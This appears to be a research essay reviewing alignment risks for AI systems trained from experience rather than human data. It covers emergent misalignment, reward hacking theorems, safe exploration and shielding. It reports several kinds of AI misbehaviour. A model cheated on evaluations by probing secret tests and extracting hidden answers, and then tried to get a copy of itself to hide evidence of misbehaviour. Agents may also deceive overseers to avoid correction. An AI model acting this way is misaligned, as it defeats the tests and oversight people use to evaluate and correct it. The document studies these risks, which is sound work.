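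Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and the model became more broadly misaligned as training went on. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and doesn't describe a persona, so they suspect that training drew on something already in the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support by showing that internal activity in the pretrained model could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning.

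If this explanation is right, a self-taught system has not learned a villainous character that a small mistake in training could bring out. A network that learned only to write flawed code might do so without misbehaving in other ways. This is an advantage, although nobody has shown it in an experiment, and a network that has never learned human language could not answer the questions used in these tests.

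Models seem to get hostile characters from human text, but the link from that text to hostile behaviour is less direct than the explanation suggests. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had rewritten it as instructions and responses. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

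Emergent misalignment is also easy to weaken. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on narrow harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat data, of which only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The repair may work for the same reason as the damage, since a model that has already learned a general idea of decent character needs only a little training to return to it. In a self-taught system, a narrow fault might stay narrow, but developers might then have to correct each fault separately.

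### Whether stories about AI change how AI behaves

If stories about hostile machines make language models more hostile, removing those stories from the training data should make the models less hostile. *Alignment Pretraining*, whose results on later training appeared in the previous section, tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model received ordinary web text. Another received the same text with documents about AI or menacing non-human minds filtered out (about 9% of the main training data). The remaining two received the ordinary text plus AI-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the data. In one model's documents the systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

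Each model then faced thousands of short scenarios and chose between two actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any later training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
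|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first set of questions and 18 on the second. This is the clearest evidence that something in ordinary human text makes a model's later behaviour worse. The size of the danger is harder to judge. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% does not show a strong preference for it. Adding stories about bad AI raised that rate by only six points on the first set and had no effect on the second.

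Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, and the filtered model's training data contained few such examples. After all four models went through the same later training, the one trained on extra stories of bad AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, it may be harder to teach a system not to deceive when it has never encountered deception.

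These were small models answering two-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. Choosing the right answer in a short scenario is also weak evidence of what an agent would do over weeks of work. The good documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment either. Even the filtered model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of human text about subjects other than AI, so the experiment cannot show how a self-taught system would behave without any human data.

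### How long a system would stay ignorant of people

Ineffable's investors have a financial reason to favour the argument that human data is dangerous. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the company's seed round, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Lightspeed's investment page, *Ineffable Intelligence*, lists Ravi Mhatre, a co-founder of the firm, as one of three partners on the deal. If Mhatre or his firm claims that less dependence on human behaviour may help alignment, the claim needs support from someone without a stake in the company.

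Lightspeed's announcement, *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), praises Silver for steadily removing human priors from AI but does not argue that this makes AI safer. Its passage on safety relies on the people in charge, saying that Silver has thought carefully about what it means to put such systems into the world.

The stronger objection to the argument is that a system could learn about people after training begins. AlphaZero learned nothing about them because its reward depended only on the board. An agent that runs a company earns reward through customers, employees and officials, so predicting them increases its reward. It could learn what they want just by watching them, like Byrnes's observer in the ice cream queue.

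Suppose a company trains an agent without human examples and rewards it for every complaint it closes. The company counts a complaint as closed when the customer stops writing. The agent tries different replies. Some solve the problem, while others confuse or discourage people until they give up, and both kinds earn the reward. After enough customers, the agent would learn how to discourage people, even though nobody gave it examples of manipulation. Human supervision would also teach it about people, because every correction shows what its supervisors notice and what they miss.

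The argument that ignorance makes an agent safer is weakest here, because leaving out human examples would then only have delayed the agent in learning how to manipulate people. It would also have deprived the agent of the human habits that might restrain it from using that knowledge.

The delay could still be useful, because developers who examined the agent before it had any contact with people would get something close to the independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant want. That advantage would shrink as the agent gained experience of people, and an agent that never stops learning, like the one Sutton and Javed plan, would keep gaining that experience.

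The argument is much stronger for a system that proves theorems or designs chips. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and a simulator can score a chip on speed and power use. If these checks supply the whole reward, the system earns no more by learning what people find persuasive, and its training gives it little chance to learn this. But if a chip-design system also earns reward when engineers approve its layouts, it can earn more by learning what engineers like and what they tend to miss.

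Kumar and Garrabrant expect agents that act directly in the real world to need models of humans. Lightspeed says that Ineffable's system will learn in "engineering environments", which might at first contain no people. Cooley describes the company's mission as building a superlearner that "discovers all knowledge from its own experience", and all knowledge would include knowledge of human beings.

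## Specifying goals through reward alone

Suppose a company asks a language model to reduce its number of open complaints. The model will probably suggest apologies, refunds and quicker replies. Although the company did not mention honesty, the law or keeping its customers, the model tends to stay within these limits because it learned from human text in which people who handle complaints mostly do so. In the earlier example, an agent rewarded only for closed complaints learned to discourage customers instead.

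A reward function is a computer program that takes a record of what happened and returns a number. Anything the program does not measure has no effect on that number. A system that starts from random behaviour has only this reward to guide it towards what its designers wanted. Even if it later worked out what they meant, it might not act on that.

Language models can follow limits that a request leaves unstated, which saves the person making the request a great deal of work, though strong reward training can override those limits. Designers who rely on reward alone have to measure everything that matters or accept the consequences of leaving something out.

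### The cost of an incomplete reward

Suppose a designer has ten units of effort to divide between a delivery robot's speed and its safety, and people value the result at ln(speed) + ln(safety). The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first units of each matter most. The designer rewards the robot for speed alone.

| Speed | Safety | Reward | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
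| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

The robot takes units from safety only because it can't get more speed any other way. Moving the first three units helps people, but moving the next three cancels the gain. The last step in the table raises speed by less than 1% and harms people by more than everything they gained earlier.

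*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective covers only some of them. The robot changes the world to raise that objective as high as it can go, or forever if it has no upper limit. Under certain conditions, this eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included.

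The main condition is that nobody can push an attribute up or down without limit and still keep people's welfare above a fixed level. The delivery robot meets it, because speed and safety cannot add up to more than ten and the value collapses as either approaches zero. More generally, the condition holds if three things are true:

- each attribute adds to welfare, and uses up a shared resource, independently of the others;
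- another unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource;
- the welfare gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

The theorem also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. If a law kept the robot's safety at one unit or more, the loss would be limited, because the worst outcome would be 9 and 1, which people value at 2.20.

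Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective can include only two of these. Whichever two they choose, people are eventually worse off than at the start.

One remedy is to make the robot hold constant every attribute omitted from the objective, so that any rise in the objective is a real gain. This is hard because designers would have to protect things they had not thought to list.

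### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a system can raise a proxy reward with no risk of lowering the true reward. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives the attic alone 1 and the other two rooms together 0, while the owner values them at 1 and 2. In this example, leaving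 rooms out is safe if together they are worth no more to the owner than any single room the proxy includes.

The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act with some probability instead of always or never. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, gets an average daily proxy score of 0.1, while one that cleans the kitchen every day gets 0. The owner values them at 0.1 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

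The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the available policies contain an *open set*, which roughly means that for at least one of them, all the action probabilities can change slightly in any direction and the result is still an available policy. Then a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that every situation is reachable, and that reward depends only on the current situation and action.

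The result follows because a policy's total score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is therefore like a point in space, and each reward function is like a direction in which the score rises. If two reward functions point in different directions, then from any policy in an open set, some small step within the set raises the score under one and lowers it under the other.

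A finite list of policies has gaps, so the harmful step may not be available. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, even if it does not match the true reward exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the points representing the policies not all lie on one line, which the original proof had assumed without stating. The theorem does not make a safe proxy easy to find, and most reinforcement learners adjust probabilities continuously, so they are closer to the first case.

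The problem remains if training is restricted to policies that score well on the proxy, or to policies that a KL penalty keeps near a human-trained base policy, because both groups include an open set. The penalty limits how far a system can exploit a faulty reward, but it does not correct the reward.

The definition of hackability is very strict, since a proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including policies that training would never find. A dishwashing reward is hackable because it ranks clean dishes above solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot will not discover how to solve climate change. Pan and colleagues, whom Skalse and colleagues cite, found reward hacking in five of nine settings with deliberately imperfect rewards. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy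 before release. That advice does not suit an agent that keeps learning after release.

In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward for some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves that, under its assumptions, rewards repaired with feedback are not hackable by this definition. This guarantee is useful if the reference policy is a competent human imitator. However, a self-taught system starts from random behaviour, and a guarantee of doing no worse than that gives little assurance of safety.

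### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. In the best-known example, the designers wanted a boat in the racing game CoastRunners to complete the course, but they rewarded the game's score, which the boat could raise by collecting items. The system learned to drive in circles collecting the items, even while the boat was on fire. Byrnes uses the case in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his response to Silver and Sutton, and suggests obvious repairs, such as removing the items or rewarding the boat for passing waypoints.

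In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward function may be correct, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the system still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

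CoinRun rewarded the agent for collecting the coin, as its designers intended. But running to the end of the level had always led to the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. Varying the coin's position across levels would have helped, but a better reward function would not have.

Human examples can help with this kind of ambiguity. A system that has learned how people play such games has a basis for treating the coin as the goal of the level. A network that starts with random parameters will learn whichever goal its design and training make easier to learn, and its designers may not know which one that is until the two goals call for different behavior.

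Byrnes argues that systems that plan ahead have a further problem, because they use a learned value function to choose between plans. The reward function scores a plan only after the system has carried it out. If the value function is wrong about an unfamiliar plan, the reward normally corrects it for next time. But if the plan was for the system to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

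He compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug. Her brain's reward system would score the drug highly if she took it, but she never does because taking it conflicts with her learned values. Some people with addictions go further and change what their brains reward, by taking medicines that make alcohol unpleasant or block the effects of opioids. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see the system act against that function and then edit it.

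### Cheating by a model trained on human text

A programming agent that earns reward when its code passes automatic tests can get the same reward by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Models that learn from automatically checked tasks may therefore learn to cheat. In June 2026, one model cheated so often that its testers could not measure its ability.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, used more than 100 coding tasks to try to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this horizon as the length of task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person.

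METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

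METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving those attempts out gave an estimate of 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

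GPT-5.6 Sol cheated even though it had been pretrained on human text, which often makes clear that looking up the answers is cheating. Learning from human text therefore does not guarantee that a model will respect the limits of a task, even when people have stated them. The result does not show whether a self-taught system would cheat more often, and METR did not establish why the model cheated. Training that rewarded passing tests is a plausible cause, but METR notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect the rate of cheating.

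### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton want to rely even less on human judgement, because they think it limits what a system can discover. If an expert rates an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn strategies the expert undervalues. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens in the world. A science agent might be rewarded for the measured strength of a new material, and an educational assistant for a student's exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting their own experience. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

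"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that an agent that maximised a single signal would not serve users' varied goals. It proposes using a neural network as the reward function. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one score, which the agent learns to raise by trial and error. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that it chooses and combines signals better.

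This creates two levels of optimisation. If φ stands for the reward network's adjustable parameters, then

- at the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward r_φ from measured signals;
- at the upper level, training looks for the φ that leads to the best user feedback.

The lower level can run for a long time between user reports, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of autonomous learning.

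Silver and Sutton claim several safety benefits for learning from experience. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or society changes, and it can notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. Its reward can also improve gradually. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use too many resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did lasting damage. They compare this to people revising the targets they set each other when someone games those targets. Real-world trials also take time, which may limit how quickly AI can improve itself. They acknowledge that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that gradual correction does not guarantee perfect alignment.

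### Whether correction would keep working

Byrnes judges the proposal by asking which behaviour would earn the most reward. A powerful agent rewarded for its user's sleep, heart rate and step count could drug the user to sleep or force them to exercise under threat of death. If a wearable tracker counted the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. Designers could forbid each of these, but the agent would then look for the next-best strategy that the rules still allowed.

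Byrnes doesn't think that a learned reward network solves this. He pictures a network that chooses weights for perhaps 100 measurements, such as company profits or a user's body mass index, with "good" and "bad" buttons for feedback. If every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a better way of choosing among them would not help. He says he may have misunderstood the design, because the paper describes it only briefly.

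A reward that would be disastrous if a system pursued it forever can still be useful for a while, which weakens this objection. In the delivery robot example, speed alone and safety alone are both terrible rewards in the long run. But a designer could start from 2 units of speed and 8 of safety, reward speed until the two were about equal, and then switch to safety whenever speed got too far ahead. This would keep the robot close to the best possible split.

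Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction of this kind can work. At each step, people look at the current state and reward the attributes that matter most. Their welfare then improves until the number of attributes they care about equally is one more than the objective can hold. The proof has demanding conditions. The robot must change the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond, and it must not waste resources. If it might waste them, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. People must also know what matters most at each step, and the robot must not interfere when they change its objective.

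Real systems may fail too quickly for users to notice in time. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for some time. Then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A user who reported satisfaction once a month could miss such a change until the harm was done.

Byrnes's stronger objection is that an agent good enough at planning will treat possible correction as another obstacle. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward or the environment before trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an agent that foresees correction might hide its intentions until its developers could no longer stop it.

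In the delivery robot example, a system that wanted speed and expected a correction at 5 and 5 would gain by making its safety figures look better than they were. The two-level design could give an agent a different reason to deceive people. Silver and Sutton note that one can view the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. An agent pursuing this objective would have no reason to prevent a reward change that pleased the user, but it would have a reason to influence what the user reported, much as the agent in the complaints example did when it silenced customers to close their complaints.

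Evidence that current models try to avoid correction is limited and comes from systems with human pretraining. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, which was fairly overt, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Developers who retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving may select for misbehaviour they cannot catch, and an outside evaluation before release cannot rule this out.

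Byrnes's essay drew a reply from Sutton on X and a long discussion among readers. One reader thought developers might have to solve specification gaming before they could build extremely capable systems, in which case the tools for alignment would be available by the time the systems became dangerous. Byrnes expected companies to fix the open dishonesty of current reasoning models by ordinary retraining, but he did not think this would work for agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reward. Another reader expected such repairs to hold in tested situations but fail in more extreme ones.

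Developers could weaken an agent's motive to resist correction by rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might help. But it would also remove the agent's ability to make good long-term plans, which Silver and Sutton regard as one of the main advantages of learning from experience.

Byrnes believes a safe reward function probably exists, but that it would differ from the ones Silver and Sutton describe. Their signals measure events in the world, and an agent can fake or force many such events. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that human social and moral drives also respond to what a person is thinking. A person who wins admiration by fraud may enjoy it less because she knows it is undeserved. A reward function that worked this way would need access to the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, so its designers would need a way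 to read what the agent's network had learned.

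## Exploring without examples of what to avoid

A reward function scores an action only after the system has taken it, so a robot with no examples of people falling downstairs may learn that stairs are dangerous by falling down them. If the fall destroys the robot, it cannot learn from the low score.

AlphaZero could explore safely because a bad move could lose it at most one game and the next game started from the usual opening position, but many mistakes in the real world are permanent.

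### Traps and the arithmetic of exploration

A *trap* is a state from which a system can no longer reach good outcomes. A robot at the bottom of a lake is in a trap, and so is a trading agent that has lost all its money. Harm to people can be just as permanent, since the system can't undo a death it has caused.

Many reinforcement learning methods have guarantees that assume *ergodicity*, which means that a system can eventually get from any state to any other if it acts suitably. With no traps to avoid, a method can explore by simply favouring states it has rarely visited. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much in this way.

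Suppose a system has 1,000 actions it has never tried, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm. The chance of trying all of them safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If people have already tried 990 of them and found them safe, only ten still carry a risk, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

Human records can also help with the other ten, because people write about accidents as well as successes. A language model can learn from text that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas, without anyone having to mix them again.

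A self-taught system may do better than 37% if it learns from small mistakes. A robot that dents itself on one step might avoid a whole staircase, although small mistakes won't help it avoid dangers that give no warning. The system could also stop early, since it has about a 90% chance of trying just 100 of the actions safely. However, a system built to make discoveries has a reason to keep going, and may have the most to gain from actions nobody has tried.

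### Why guaranteed optimal behaviour is dangerous

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that some agents have to explore so much that they cannot stay safe. If an agent is guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any environment, then under one assumption it will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

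In their setting, the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment sets the probabilities of what the agent receives, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent has to be ready for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments with traps and no restarts. The value of a policy at time t is the expected weighted average of its future rewards:

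V = expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the weight on that step.

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. Both definitions come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). They compare the agent with the best policy available from its current situation, so a robot at the bottom of a lake counts as optimal if no policy could get it out. An agent that meets either definition can't stay safe, even though its past mistakes don't count against it.

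The theorem's one condition is the No Heaven Assumption, under which no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1. This means the agent may sometimes earn the maximum reward, but it can't find a way to earn nearly maximal reward forever.

The theorem also needs a definition of when an event remains possible. Cohen and his co-authors call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a set number of steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε above zero. They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being accessible. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the result also requires the recurring situation to take up a positive share of the agent's time.

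The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button twice and will never press it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment is identical except that a third press brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes the third press, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the button is within reach, but the agent's value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven Assumption. The gap between these values never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in an environment where the definition requires it to be. The argument works for any number of presses and any plan that a computer could carry out.

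The rest of the proof uses the same arithmetic as the example of 1,000 actions. If each attempt at a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this limit is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.0045% after 10,000. It approaches zero as the attempts continue, so the agent survives only if destruction stops being accessible.

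Cohen and colleagues call this second outcome incapacitation, because they think an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. The mathematics doesn't require this interpretation. A robot in a padded room might also be unable to destroy itself, and the paper notes that parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

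The theorem covers any event, including harm to other people. If the event is "the agent kills someone", the agent will eventually kill someone unless it loses the opportunity.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes an ideal agent. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that no agent a computer could run meets the standard. The theorem also sets no time limit, so even an ideal agent might survive for a very long time.

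Cohen and colleagues also tested approximate versions of three asymptotically optimal designs on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step once an agent entered it. All three explored until they fell into traps. A fourth design, which left exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were, earned more reward.

The theorem does not cover agents that settle for less than optimal behaviour. One such agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. It may stop exploring once it expects more value from not exploring.

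The paper illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the reward staying at 0 forever and a 25% probability to it already being 1 at the first step. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Trying the unknown action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

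Suppose the agent tries the unknown action again at step 100 and still gets no reward. It now assigns a probability of at least 102/103 that the action never yields a reward. Another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the safe 0.5 from then on. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given what their theorem shows about the alternative.

Settling for less protects an agent only if it stops exploring before it takes a fatal action. In this example, the agent explores at the first step, when it knows least. If the unknown action had been a trap, the agent would have needed some reason to suspect it beforehand, which human examples can provide. But human examples would not save an agent that had to be optimal in every computable environment, because the theorem applies whatever data the agent starts with.

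### Limits on expected cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the system a cost signal as well as a reward. The designers choose what adds to the cost, such as a collision or a moment above the speed limit, and set a limit d. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ whenever the cost is above d.

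In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of handling costs on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every policy for 500 million steps and counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode (one run of the task) was below 25. In one task, Point Push, a robot has to push a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. The table gives results for three of the methods and for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs.

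| Method | Safe results across all tasks and levels | Reward on hardest Point Push | Cost on hardest Point Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no limit on cost | 12% | 49.5 | 461.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts λ | 96% | 5.8 | 24.9 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 13.9 | 25.6 |
| FOCOPS, which restricts each policy update | 83% | 40.8 | 24.3 |

The constraints work in one sense, since FOCOPS cut the cost on this task by about 95% and kept most of the reward. Many of the failures were only slightly over the limit, and P3O never finished more than 4 units above it. But the safest method overall, PPO-Lagrangian, lost nearly 90% of the reward on this task.

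These figures describe the finished policies, which may have caused far more harm while they were learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. By this stricter standard, the CRAX results are much worse. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, P3O's final policy had a cost of 19.3, well within the cost limit. But its average excess over the cost limit during training was larger than the limit itself.

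Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four constrained methods this way, and all four noticeably broke the limit in Point Push and in a task that involved circling inside a boundary. The researchers explain that an agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes this as a fundamental obstacle for the whole field.

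Some of these violations are avoidable. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) traces many of them to systems that underestimate future costs. Its method keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an extra cost for approaching them. This significantly reduced violations in the paper's experiments. The memory contains only states the system has already visited, so the method helps most when the system survives its first mistake.

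A limit on average cost also suits harms like battery use or motor wear better than it suits deaths. If each death counts as one unit of cost, a limit of 0.001 per episode permits an average of one death in every 1,000 episodes. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit should be zero where any violation would be a catastrophe. They compared their method with ten others that had a limit of zero. In a difficult task where a simulated robot had to reach goals without touching hazards, their method completed 68% of episodes without a violation. The highest rate was 88%, from a method that stayed safe largely by failing at the task and earned negative reward.

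Wagner and colleagues say that safe exploration is outside the scope of their work, and assume that training takes place in a simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no harm. That assumption would not hold for the agent Sutton and Javed plan, which would keep learning in the real world.

### Shields

*Shielding* checks each action before the system takes it. Designers write a formal definition of what is unsafe and supply a model of how actions change the environment. A program uses the model to calculate each action's risk and blocks or replaces any that are too dangerous. If the designers allow a 1% risk and the model predicts a 4% chance that a robot will slide into a stairwell if it goes straight ahead, the shield makes it go another way.

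The program has to look several steps ahead, because a harmless corridor might lead only to a drop. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related approach that starts from a set of states known to be safe. The system estimates whether nearby states are safe, and moves into one only if it can get there and back safely. This requires a safe starting point and dangers that can be predicted from neighbouring states.

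Unlike a cost limit, a shield can protect the system from its first action onward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict safety guarantees throughout training, but only for problems with a finite number of states and known safety dynamics, meaning the designers know how likely each action is to lead somewhere dangerous. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that this requirement is "seldom met in practice". *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides software that makes shields much easier to build, but someone still has to specify the model the shield relies on. People therefore supply the knowledge of danger even though they give no examples, and the shield may miss any hazard they leave out.

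A system can also learn the model or the risk estimates for itself, but the guarantee is then weaker. *Robust Shielding* learns a range for each probability from samples and plans for the worst case, so its shield is safe with high confidence rather than with certainty. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk instead of a model, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. It leaves to future work the problem of safety early in training, when a self-taught system has the least experience to learn from.

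### Practising inside a learned world model

The Dreamer systems let an agent make most of its mistakes in imagination. Like MuZero, they learn a world model from real experience, but they use it to train the agent rather than to search for its next move. The agent improves its policy and value function by practising on imagined runs of about 15 steps, using the value function to estimate the reward beyond them. It then acts in the real environment to collect more data, which improves the model.

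This reduces the number of real mistakes, because the agent can replay one bad fall in thousands of simulated variations. But the model can be wrong about conditions missing from its data. If a robot has driven only on dry floors, its model may predict that wet floors behave the same way. More simulated trips will repeat that error, which will show up only when the robot drives onto a real wet floor. Hand-built simulators can also differ from reality, but their designers can include hazards that the robot has never encountered.

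*RECREG* (2026) combines shielding with DreamerV3. It uses imagined futures and a learned estimate of danger to decide whether an action is safe. Its guarantee holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

Checking calibration is hard when the harm is rare and permanent. To be 95% confident that an action's risk is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 real trials without an accident. If the risk is actually 0.1%, those trials have a 95% chance of causing at least one accident.

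## How well people can predict self-taught systems

Developers would need fewer dangerous trials if they could predict what a system will do. They might predict whether it will reach its goal or which actions it will take along the way. The first is often much easier to predict. Anyone who knows AlphaZero's record against Stockfish can be fairly sure that it won't lose the next game, but very few people could name its next ten moves.

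To make a system safe, people need to predict how it will reach a result as well as what the result will be. In the complaints example, the company could correctly predict that its agent would reduce the number of open complaints without knowing whether it would do this by paying refunds or by wearing customers down.

A system's actions become harder to predict when it is more skilled than the people watching it. A chess player who could always work out AlphaZero's next move could play those moves herself and be as strong as AlphaZero. If she is weaker, she must mispredict some of its moves, including some that matter. Running a copy of the program would show her its choice, but only in the positions she thinks of testing.

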